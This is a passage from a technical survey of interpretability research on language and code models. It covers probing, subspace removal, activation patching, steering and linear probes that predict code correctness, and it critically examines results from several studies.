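A probe could easily find phrase boundaries in BERT, but removing this information didn't lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the property. But they removed the information only just before the output, so earlier layers could already have used it. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

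The result for dependency links is hard to interpret for a different reason. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whichever directions are removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two methods that remove only one direction per label. Mean projection removes the difference between the average vector of a label and the average of all other vectors. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Each cell in the table gives BERT's accuracy after the targeted removal, then after a random removal of the same size.

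| Method | Dependency links | 45 tags | 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases. This is expected for dependency links, because INLP needed 779 projections, and removing 779 random directions from a 768-number vector leaves nothing. The other methods removed 41 directions, which lowered performance by 7 to 15 points, while removing 41 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. BERT therefore uses dependency labels, or something closely correlated with them, but far less than the original 87-point drop suggested.

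The layer with the highest probe score may not be the one where the model relies on the information. *LEACE* (2023) found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had its largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers.

### A syntactic subspace and its control

Matching brackets is a simple part of code syntax. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied it in Pythia-1B, a general language model whose training data included source code. The model had to continue strings with four kinds of nested brackets. The correct closing bracket always matches the most recent opener that is still open, so a conventional program would keep the open brackets in a stack. The experiment had four steps:

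1. The researchers switched off each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward networks in turn, and used further tests to find out which ones the task needed and what each did.
2. They fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes which places in the stack are filled, and with which kind of bracket.
3. On new strings, they subtracted this subspace from the output of the components that update the stack, and counted how often the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket.
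4. They did the same with random 24-dimensional subspaces.

Removing the stack subspace lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random 24-dimensional subspaces instead left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is good evidence that Pythia-1B uses its record of open brackets.

A stricter control would remove a subspace that is just as active but encodes something else, such as token position. Random directions usually carry less of a component's output than directions fitted to that output, so removing the same number of them usually changes the output less. The accuracy measure also counts an opening bracket as an error, even though one is usually a legal continuation, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from extra opening brackets instead of wrong closing ones.

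*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a very different result for tiny two-layer transformers trained only on bracket strings. Probes could estimate the nesting depth and, less well, the distance between two brackets in the tree. Removing eight of the distance probe's directions lowered accuracy on widely separated bracket pairs by only 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Blocking attention from each closing position to the matching opener lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

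They conclude that the models depend on attention to the right bracket, not on the depth and distance that probes can recover. The distance result supports this only weakly, because the probe's estimates correlated at just 0.35 with the true distances, so there was little to remove. The depth probe was better, with a correlation of 0.67, and removing depth had no effect in the harder versions of the task.

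A further test suggests that the probe directions do help the model find the right bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed them from the queries and keys that control attention, the weight on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. Some of the drop may reflect the size of the removal, which took out up to 32 dimensions in a model with 64. But the test shows how a removal experiment can miss a model's use of information by intervening at the wrong point.

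### Patching hidden states between two programs

Patching replaces information instead of deleting it. A researcher runs a model on two programs, copies a hidden state from one run into the same place in the other, and then computes the remaining layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists other replacements, including an average over many inputs, a vector of zeros, and noise.

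The following pair could test for a data-flow edge. The model has to predict what each program prints.

```
Program 1        Program 2
a = 3            a = 1
b = 7            b = 9
c = a            c = b
print(c)         print(c)
```

Suppose the researcher copies the hidden state at the end of line 3 from program 2 into program 1.

| Prediction after the patch | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|
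| 3 | nothing that changed the answer |
| 7 | the link from `c` to `b` |
| 9 | the value of `b` in program 2 |

The two programs need different numbers because otherwise a copied link and a copied value would give the same answer.

Of the existing experiments, the patching by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a causal test of data flow. They patched individual attention heads using two programs that differ only in the number at the start of a chain of assignments, so the patches track a value rather than a data-flow link. Heads in the middle layers passed the number along the chain, and three heads in the last layer moved it to the output position. But the model did not always follow the chain. If the number was on the first line and the chain had several steps, an early layer usually moved it straight to the end of the program, a shortcut the model had learned earlier in training and kept.

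A successful patch can also be trivial. Sharma and colleagues restored the correct answer every time by patching the closing position after the last attention step. They point out that this was guaranteed, because everything the model computes afterwards depends only on the patched vector. More informatively, patching the same position before that step restored nothing.

Failed patching experiments can also be misleading. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small group of components determines which programming language a model writes. In ten code models, they copied activations (internal outputs) from a prompt in Rust, C# or PHP into a matching Python prompt, and checked whether the model then preferred the other language's keywords. It did so in only 2 of 45 combinations of model, language and search settings. Copying C# activations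 into CodeLlama even made it prefer Python more strongly. Kumar and colleagues explain that the C# activations came from the middle of a function, while the Python prompt had just reached the start of one. The patch therefore put the model in a state that never occurs normally, and the model fell back on its most likely continuation.

The number of components the search could keep also affected whether the preference seemed to come from a small group of them. With a limit of 12, 1 of 15 base-model settings produced a group that beat random groups of the same size. With a limit of 40, 6 did. A claim that a model stores syntax in a particular place therefore needs results for several limits.

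### Steering

Steering, the method that corrected type predictions, tests whether a direction can change the output, not whether the model normally relies on it.

To steer models from Python toward another language, Kumar and colleagues added the average difference between activations in that language and in Python, at strengths from 1 to 8. In 9 of 45 settings, the other language's syntax became the most likely next token, but four of these needed a strength of at least 4, which made the output repetitive. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the C# vector also put more than 120 C# markers into unrelated outputs that should have had none. Steering results therefore need a test on unrelated prompts and a comparison with random vectors.

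A more selective edit gives better evidence of use. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed how BERT's hidden states encoded relative clauses, such as "that the guard lost" in "the keys that the guard lost", using a method meant to leave the rest of the vector intact. BERT's word predictions changed as English grammar requires, and the effect partly carried over between different types of relative clause. This is direct evidence that a model uses at least one kind of syntactic boundary in English.

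### Do better probe scores go with better syntax?

If models use the syntax that probes find, models with higher probe scores might also make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, 2025) tested this on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them decoder-only. They trained three probes on English newspaper text to recover dependency trees: a structural probe, a version limited to rotating and rescaling the vectors, and a probe that predicts which word each word attaches to.

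They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of 67 test sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, as in "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The researchers then fitted the line

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

across the models. The table gives the adjusted R², which is the share of the variation between models that the probe score explains, corrected for chance. It can fall slightly below zero. The p-values are in brackets.

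| Probe | All of BLiMP | Subject-verb agreement | Filler-gap dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 (0.117) | 0.007 (1.0) | −0.033 (1.0) |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.035 (0.157) | 0.014 (1.0) | −0.027 (1.0) |
| Attachment | −0.033 (0.998) | 0.041 (1.0) | −0.028 (1.0) |

Of 13 types of grammar, only agreement between pronouns such as "himself" and the words they refer to was significantly related to probe scores. Agarwal and colleagues don't trust that result, because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted one of the other types.

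They also looked at individual sentences in four difficult test sets. For subject-verb agreement, for example, they checked whether the probe had linked the subject to the verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases, which is about as often as two unrelated tests with success rates near one half would agree.

The results don't rule out a modest relationship. The structural probe's R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57. The study also doesn't test whether an individual model uses its syntactic information. Every model might depend on this information and have enough of it that small differences in probe scores don't affect the outcome.

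None of the 32 models is a specialised code model, so the result doesn't establish the same for code models, but it does caution against assuming that one with a higher AST-Probe score will write better code. The same comparison would be easy to run on code, since a compiler can label the pairs. Simple pairs, such as code with and without a closing bracket, might be too easy to reveal differences between the models. Troshin and Chirkova's undeclared-variable programs would be harder, because both versions follow the grammar and only one follows the scope rules.

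### What the model's remaining layers can read

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the information that a probe can read with the information that the model itself can read. They used 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single-digit answer. At every layer, they read the hidden state of the last prompt token in two ways.

The researchers used a linear probe to predict the answer from the hidden state, and called the answer available if the probe succeeded. They also copied the hidden state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and ran the model's remaining layers. They called the answer ready if the model then favoured the right digit, after correcting for any digit it already favoured when given only the question.

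In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe could recover the answer from a layer's vector an average of 10.7 layers before the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from such a vector. This gap is about 38% of the model's depth. In all 16 models tested, the average gap was between 24% and 42% of depth.

The gap also helps explain errors. In one task, the researchers increased the nested function calls from one to three. The share of programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got right after reaching the ready stage fell from 61.1% to 2.5%. The share that reached the ready stage also fell, from about 79% to 40%, although the probe still found the answer at about the same layer.

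Many of the failed runs contained a usable answer. In some programs, the answer was ready at one layer but the final output was wrong. Putting the earlier hidden state back at a later layer corrected an average of 47.8% of these outputs. In other programs, the answer was available but never ready, and the same method corrected 22% to 38% of the outputs.

The readiness test is stricter than normal use because it removes the code, which later layers can attend to in an ordinary run. A hidden state that encodes where to find the answer could therefore fail the test and still be useful to the model. The probes also targeted the program's result, not its syntax or data flow. A similar test for a data-flow edge would need a question that the model can answer only from that edge.

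### Hidden states and the model's own answers

Outside code, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found that hidden states can separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own probabilities do. They tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. From 50 questions with known answers, they calculated

δ = average of [h(question, right answer) − mean h(question, wrong answers)]

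and then chose the answer to each new question whose hidden state had the largest dot product with δ. The table compares this with choosing the answer the model considers most probable, on a set of science questions.

| Model | Most probable answer | Direction δ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 66.5% |

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a direction calculated from the test's own questions gained 38 to 52 points. Armstrong and colleagues infer that the models contain more information about correctness than their output reflects.

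The direction had an advantage in this comparison because it used 50 labelled examples, while the probabilities used none. An answer's probability also depends on its wording, and correct answers may share a style that δ picks up. Directions from different kinds of question were nearly perpendicular in two of the three models compared, so the method did not find a general signal of correctness. The result still clearly shows that a simple readout can find information that the model's ordinary output leaves partly unused.

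### Asking a model to write out the structure

Researchers can also test a model by asking it to write out the structure itself. In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan asked language models for the syntax trees, data-flow graphs and call graphs (which functions call which) of Java and C/C++ code. They compared GPT-4o and Gemini with two open models, CodeLlama and the research model Jam. The reference answers came from standard tools, such as srcML for the syntax trees.

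All the models did poorly on these static analysis tasks, although they were good at writing, summarising and translating code. Su and McMillan then fine-tuned the open models on static analysis. For Java syntax trees, they used 25,000 methods for CodeLlama and 52 million for Jam. This helped with simple static analysis, but not with the harder kinds or with ordinary programming tasks. Fine-tuning on programming tasks didn't improve static analysis either.

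Su and McMillan observed that human programmers rely on static analysis. If code models worked similarly, practice in one skill should help with the other. The lack of transfer counts against that idea. It is weaker evidence about hidden states, because printing a complete tree in XML requires a model to know the format and keep track of a long output. People likewise speak grammatically without being able to diagram a sentence. Probes recovered the types of function arguments from CodeLlama almost perfectly, so a model can do poorly on a written task and still hold well-organised information. The models in the study are also several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of what current models can write out.

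### The missing experiments on code models

No published experiment seems to have removed a syntax-tree or data-flow subspace from a pretrained code model and measured how its predictions change. Several causal studies of code models change other things, such as the input. *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?* (2024) hides tokens from particular types of AST node and estimates the effect on accuracy, correcting for factors such as program length and tree height. *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (2023) varies the input code and the model's settings. Both methods can show which parts of a program affect a model's predictions, but not which internal representation the model uses.

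*CodeCircuit* (2026) intervenes inside a model. In its example, a faulty binary search contains the line `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. After the intervention, the model writes `high = mid - 1`. The aim was to correct the code, so the result doesn't identify a syntactic or data-flow representation.

Most of the tools for a direct test already exist. Researchers could remove the AST-Probe's syntactic subspace from CodeBERT, as Ji and colleagues removed the stack subspace from Pythia-1B, and check that a second probe can no longer recover the tree. If CodeBERT uses the tree, the removal should worsen its predictions mainly for tokens that depend on nesting, such as closing brackets, and much less for tokens that the neighbouring words determine. Removing an equally active subspace unrelated to syntax should not produce the same pattern.

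## Does recoverable structure show that a model understands what code does?

Without running the program, a compiler can work out most of the structure that probes recover. Some of this structure, such as where a variable's value comes from, concerns meaning, but it doesn't determine what the program returns. Researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar probe scores about whether models understand code, partly because they use the word "semantics" for different things.

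### From grammar to equivalence

The properties in these studies fall into four levels.

| Level | A question about `cap_value` | Properties that researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Is line 4 inside the `if`? | node types, tree distances, whole syntax trees |
| Static semantics | Where can the returned `y` come from, and what type does it have? | scopes, data-flow edges, dependence and control-flow graphs, types |
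| Dynamic semantics | What does `cap_value(7, 5)` return? | outputs of short programs, success on tests |
| Equivalence | Does another function return the same value for every input? | rewritten versions of a program, different solutions to one problem |

Equivalence is the hardest to establish, because no algorithm can decide it for all programs. For whole numbers, `cap_value` is equivalent to a function that contains only `return min(x, limit)`, although the two have different syntax trees and data flow.

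Data-flow edges and types capture part of a program's meaning, because they limit which values can reach a line, but they don't determine its behaviour. For example, changing `>` to `<` on line 3 of `cap_value` makes the function return the larger of its two arguments instead of the smaller. The shape of the syntax tree, the data-flow edges, the control-flow graph and the types all stay the same, so perfect probes for these properties would give identical results for both versions. Recovering data flow or types is therefore evidence that a model represents more than grammar, but not that it represents what the function does.

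### Do control-flow probes reach run-time behaviour?

Ma and colleagues claim more for their probes. They describe their task on long-range dependences as "going beyond static analysis to how the program would behave when run" and call the control-flow graph an approximate execution trace.

The labels don't support the claim that a model understands what code does, because they come from Joern, which never runs the program. Any one run of `cap_value` takes only one of the two control-flow edges that leave line 3, but a perfect probe would recover both. The control-flow graph does rule out some orders of execution, so a model that encodes the graph encodes something about every possible run, and the claim holds in that weaker sense.

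For the same reason, the low scores on control flow don't show that the models have trouble with execution. Control-flow edges mostly join consecutive statements, which may share no variables, while statements linked by data dependence usually share a name. The attention counts also suggest that distance matters. In Java, 129 of CodeBERT's 144 heads gave extra weight to statements linked by control flow and only 65 did so for control dependence, even though the probes scored higher on control dependence. Heads that favour nearby text would produce this pattern.

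A probe for run-time behaviour needs labels from actual runs, such as whether line 4 executes in `cap_value(7, 5)`. According to *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), Jin and Rinard (2024) used such labels to probe a transformer trained on programs for a simple grid world. Linear probes on its hidden states recovered both current and future execution states. This shows that a transformer can learn to encode execution states, but the model was trained only on grid-world programs, so the result doesn't establish that CodeBERT or StarCoder has learned to do the same.

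### Three interpretations of the probe results

Ma and colleagues conclude that all four of their smaller models can learn code semantics. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) go further in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* and argue that code models acquire a robust representation of what programs compute. Their main argument is that there is often just one natural way to write a given computation, so a model that learns which code is likely also learns which computations are likely. It would be evidence against this view if a probe gave the same answer after a small edit to the text changed the program's behaviour.

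Troshin and Chirkova hold that the models know basic properties of code but lack a deeper semantic understanding. In support of this, the models they tested did well on scopes but hardly better than word counts at recognising correct contest submissions. Their view would be wrong if a probe could reliably recover run-time facts and a baseline with access to the same text could not. Chen and colleagues came close to showing this with probes that recovered the outputs of short Python programs. With only ten possible digits, a probe would sometimes be right at a layer by luck, but the main findings held when the researchers required correct answers at two or three layers in a row. Chen and colleagues' main model is about three years newer than CodeT5 and PLBART, which Troshin and Chirkova tested, so each group could be right about its own models.

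A more sceptical view is that probes mostly detect names, layout and familiar phrases. Anand and colleagues lean towards this view, suspecting that larger and fine-tuned models rely on shortcuts and memorised code. The best argument for it is that simple name matching would find most data-flow edges. Probe scores that held up after renaming and tracked small changes in a program's behaviour would be evidence against it.

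There is also a philosophical objection that language models may not capture meaning if meaning is the relation between a linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate (Bender and Koller, 2020). Ahmed and colleagues discuss this objection but avoid the dispute by restricting their claim to the semantics of programs, which can be defined precisely without reference to intentions.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* reports both kinds of test that sceptics call for. The study covers 11 variable roles, such as adding up values or keeping the best value so far, and five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Static rules assigned the labels, so the task belongs to static semantics even though the roles describe how values change over time. The researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing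 gives 0.5.

Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered the probes' AUC by only about 0.01, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The AUC of a classifier that used only the name fell from 0.602 to 0.492. When an edit removed the variable's role, the probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only short character sequences from the preceding code.

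So the hidden states contain more than these surface cues. But in yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables. The edit lowered the score, but usually not enough to change the decision. Much of what the probes responded to was still present after the behaviour had changed.

### Changing the form and keeping the meaning

Ahmed and colleagues tested the models without a probe. They hid a comparison operator in a Java function and had the model fill it in, as in masked language modelling. They then rewrote the function so that it did the same thing but needed a different operator, and repeated the test. In Python, one of their changes, the block swap, would look like this:

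```
Original               Blocks swapped
if x > limit:          if x ? limit:
    return limit           return x
else:                  else:
    return x               return limit
```

The original operator is `>`, and after the block swap the correct answer is its exact opposite, `<=`. Their other change, the operand swap, turns `x > limit` into `limit < x`. They collected 1,425 examples for the block swap and 9,126 for the operand swap, after removing cases where the order of evaluation might matter. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The CodeBERT version here was trained only with masked language modelling.

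| Change | Model | Original | Rewritten | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block swap | RoBERTa | 48.1 | 29.0 | 1.9 |
| | CodeBERT | 84.6 | 63.7 | 59.0 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 88.0 | 68.3 | 65.2 |
| Operand swap | RoBERTa | 52.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| | CodeBERT | 93.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 95.3 | 92.1 | 90.7 |

Guessing operators according to their frequency never scored above 38% in 1,000 simulations. RoBERTa almost never got both versions of a block swap right, as one would expect from a model that usually predicts the same operator for both. Yet the AST-Probe had recovered syntax trees from RoBERTa nearly as well as from CodeBERT, so a probe can recover syntax trees from a model that fails a simple test of what code means.

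GraphCodeBERT's results were fairly robust. It gave two correct answers on 65.2% of block swaps. Renaming local variables lowered that share only to 64.6%, while moving the condition into a separate Boolean variable lowered it to 52.5%. Memorised conditions don't explain the result, because in 55% of the examples neither version of the condition appeared in the training data, and the model still got both answers right in 53% of those cases.

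The results for individual operators are much less impressive. Swapping the operands of `==` or `!=` doesn't change the operator, and these two make up 84% of the examples in the operand-swap breakdown. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from 92% to 67% where the correct answer changed from `<` to `>`, and from 58% to 11% where it changed from `<=` to `>=`.

The block swap exchanges `==` and `!=`, and GraphCodeBERT still got about 80% of those cases right. For the four operators that compare size, it was right in 143 of 245 cases before the swap and only 56 afterwards. Familiar patterns could explain part of this difference. Code that creates an object often follows `== null`, and code that uses the object often follows `!= null`, so the next block can reveal the operator.

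Some of the predictions counted as errors may be correct. Ahmed and colleagues report that the model's operator often differed from the original only in whether it included equality, for example `>` instead of `>=`. In the example above, `<` works as well as `<=`, because both branches return the same value when `x` equals `limit`. Running the completed programs would have been a fairer test than comparing operators.

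They also compared hidden states. For each function, they made two versions with swapped blocks. One used the opposite operator, which kept it equivalent to the original, while the other kept the old operator, which made it closer in wording but changed what it did. The equivalent version's hidden states were closer to the original's, by an average of 28% in CodeBERT and 16% in GraphCodeBERT. However, keeping the old operator often produces strange code, such as a function that uses an object only when it doesn't exist. The difference in hidden states may reflect this strangeness rather than the change in meaning. A better comparison would use programs that behave differently but look equally normal, such as functions for the minimum and the maximum.

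The clone test in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* has a similar weakness, because two solutions to the same problem also share a topic. Distinguishing a correct solution from one with a small bug would be a stricter test of equivalence.

Chen and colleagues found that a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, also treats some equivalent programs differently. They compared loops with versions that write out every step:

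```
Loop                   Written out
s = 2                  s = 2
for i in range(3):     s = s + 1
    s = s + 1          s = s + 1
print(s)               s = s + 1
                       print(s)
```

A probe could find the answer at about the same layer for the loop and the written-out version. After that, the answer more often became usable by the model's remaining layers when the program was a loop. For programs that update two linked variables, the researchers traced the difference to the feed-forward networks in layers 25 and 26. Copying their outputs from the loop into the written-out version removed 83% of the gap in support for the right answer and corrected 13 of 70 wrong predictions. Copying outputs from a random program removed 30% of the gap and corrected none. The model can therefore compute the same answer for two equivalent programs but leave it in a less usable form for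 one of them.

### Can hidden states reveal whether code is correct?

Whether a program passes its tests depends on its behaviour, so a probe that could predict this from the code would be strong evidence that the model represents dynamic semantics. Several 2026 studies report successful probes for correctness, but predicting whether a model will solve a problem is different from predicting whether a program it has read is correct.

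In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's solution to a programming problem would pass. The probe used the hidden state of the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved 40% of 444 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark on its first attempt.

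Longer problem descriptions might simply be harder, so Di Cicco also removed the linear effect of prompt length from every number in the hidden state:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼn)

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt, and aⱼ and bⱼ come from a regression on the training problems. The table gives the average AUC over 50 random divisions of the data.

| Input to the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 |
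| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state without the linear effect of length | 0.842 |

Length therefore explains little of the result, and non-linear models of length did no better than 0.657. Difficulty is a more likely explanation. The benchmark divides its problems into easy, medium and hard, but Di Cicco doesn't report how well these labels or the words of the problem would predict success. In addition, the model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt, so the probe may partly predict which problems need long solutions.

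The probe estimates the model's chance of solving a problem, not whether a particular program is correct. It uses the hidden state from before the model writes any code, which is the same for every attempt at the same prompt. If the model wrote one correct and one incorrect solution, the probe would give both the same score.

Silva and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which models work as coding agents that read files, edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. They collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks from real software projects. Linear probes predicted whether the current version of the code passed its tests, with an AUC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

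That control shows that the hidden states carry a signal, but not that the signal comes from the code. The agent's context can also include test results and its own comments on them, which a probe could pick up. A classifier trained on the text of the recent steps would show how much of the signal those results and comments explain.

The probes could also predict the test result of later versions of the code. For Laguna, AUC was about 0.8 for the current version, but for the version 25 steps later it fell to 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other. Silva and colleagues infer that the agents represent programs they haven't written yet, but there are simpler explanations. Half of all runs had at most two edits, so the code 25 steps later was often the same as the current code. Some tasks are also easier than others, which would keep the AUC above 0.5 however far ahead the probes predict.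 The researchers ran each task up to ten times, so they could test both explanations by comparing runs on the same task and counting only cases where the result later changed.

Other studies apply the probe to finished code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), for example, uses the hidden states of all the code tokens in an answer, partly to find faulty lines. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) examined how reliable such methods are. They calculated a direction from the average difference between the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs, much as Armstrong and colleagues did with answers to questions, and scored new programs by how far their hidden states point along it. The main test was to choose the correct program from four candidates, where guessing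 gives 25%. All four candidates were written for the same task, so a method can't find the correct one by detecting how hard the task is.

None of the 576 tested combinations of settings, data and models was best everywhere. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries, averaging the hidden states over the whole answer gave 71% to 77% accuracy across four models, compared with 48% to 54% for the last token alone. On HumanEval, a set of shorter problems, the last token did better, with 65% to 75% against 50% to 64%. Accuracy also depended on the training data, averaging 52% on BigCodeBench with directions from the same benchmark, 35% with directions from another benchmark and 22% with directions from artificial tasks.

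The usual training pairs match the benchmark's own correct solution with a model's failed attempt, so the two programs can differ in style and algorithm as well as correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made pairs that differ only in one small fault, such as `a - b` in place of `a + b`, and kept only the faulty programs that failed the tests. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Usual pairs: choose from four candidates | One-fault pairs: choose from two | One-fault pairs: choose from four candidates |
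|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 56.7 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| HumanEval | 52.8 | 71.6 | 47.6 |

On BigCodeBench, a direction that separated correct programs from their faulty copies did worse than guessing when used to choose between independent solutions. The choice of layer was part of the problem, but accuracy was still only 32.9% when the researchers chose the layer using BigCodeBench itself. Adding rewritten versions of the faulty programs, with changes such as new variable names, made almost no difference.

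Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that recognising a fault in a copy is different from judging an independent solution. A direction for correctness in general should have worked on both tasks. A direction trained on the usual pairs may also separate the benchmark authors' code from model-written code, which would improve its results on that benchmark even if it didn't reflect what the code does. Training and testing only on model-written solutions, some that pass and some that fail, would remove this cue.
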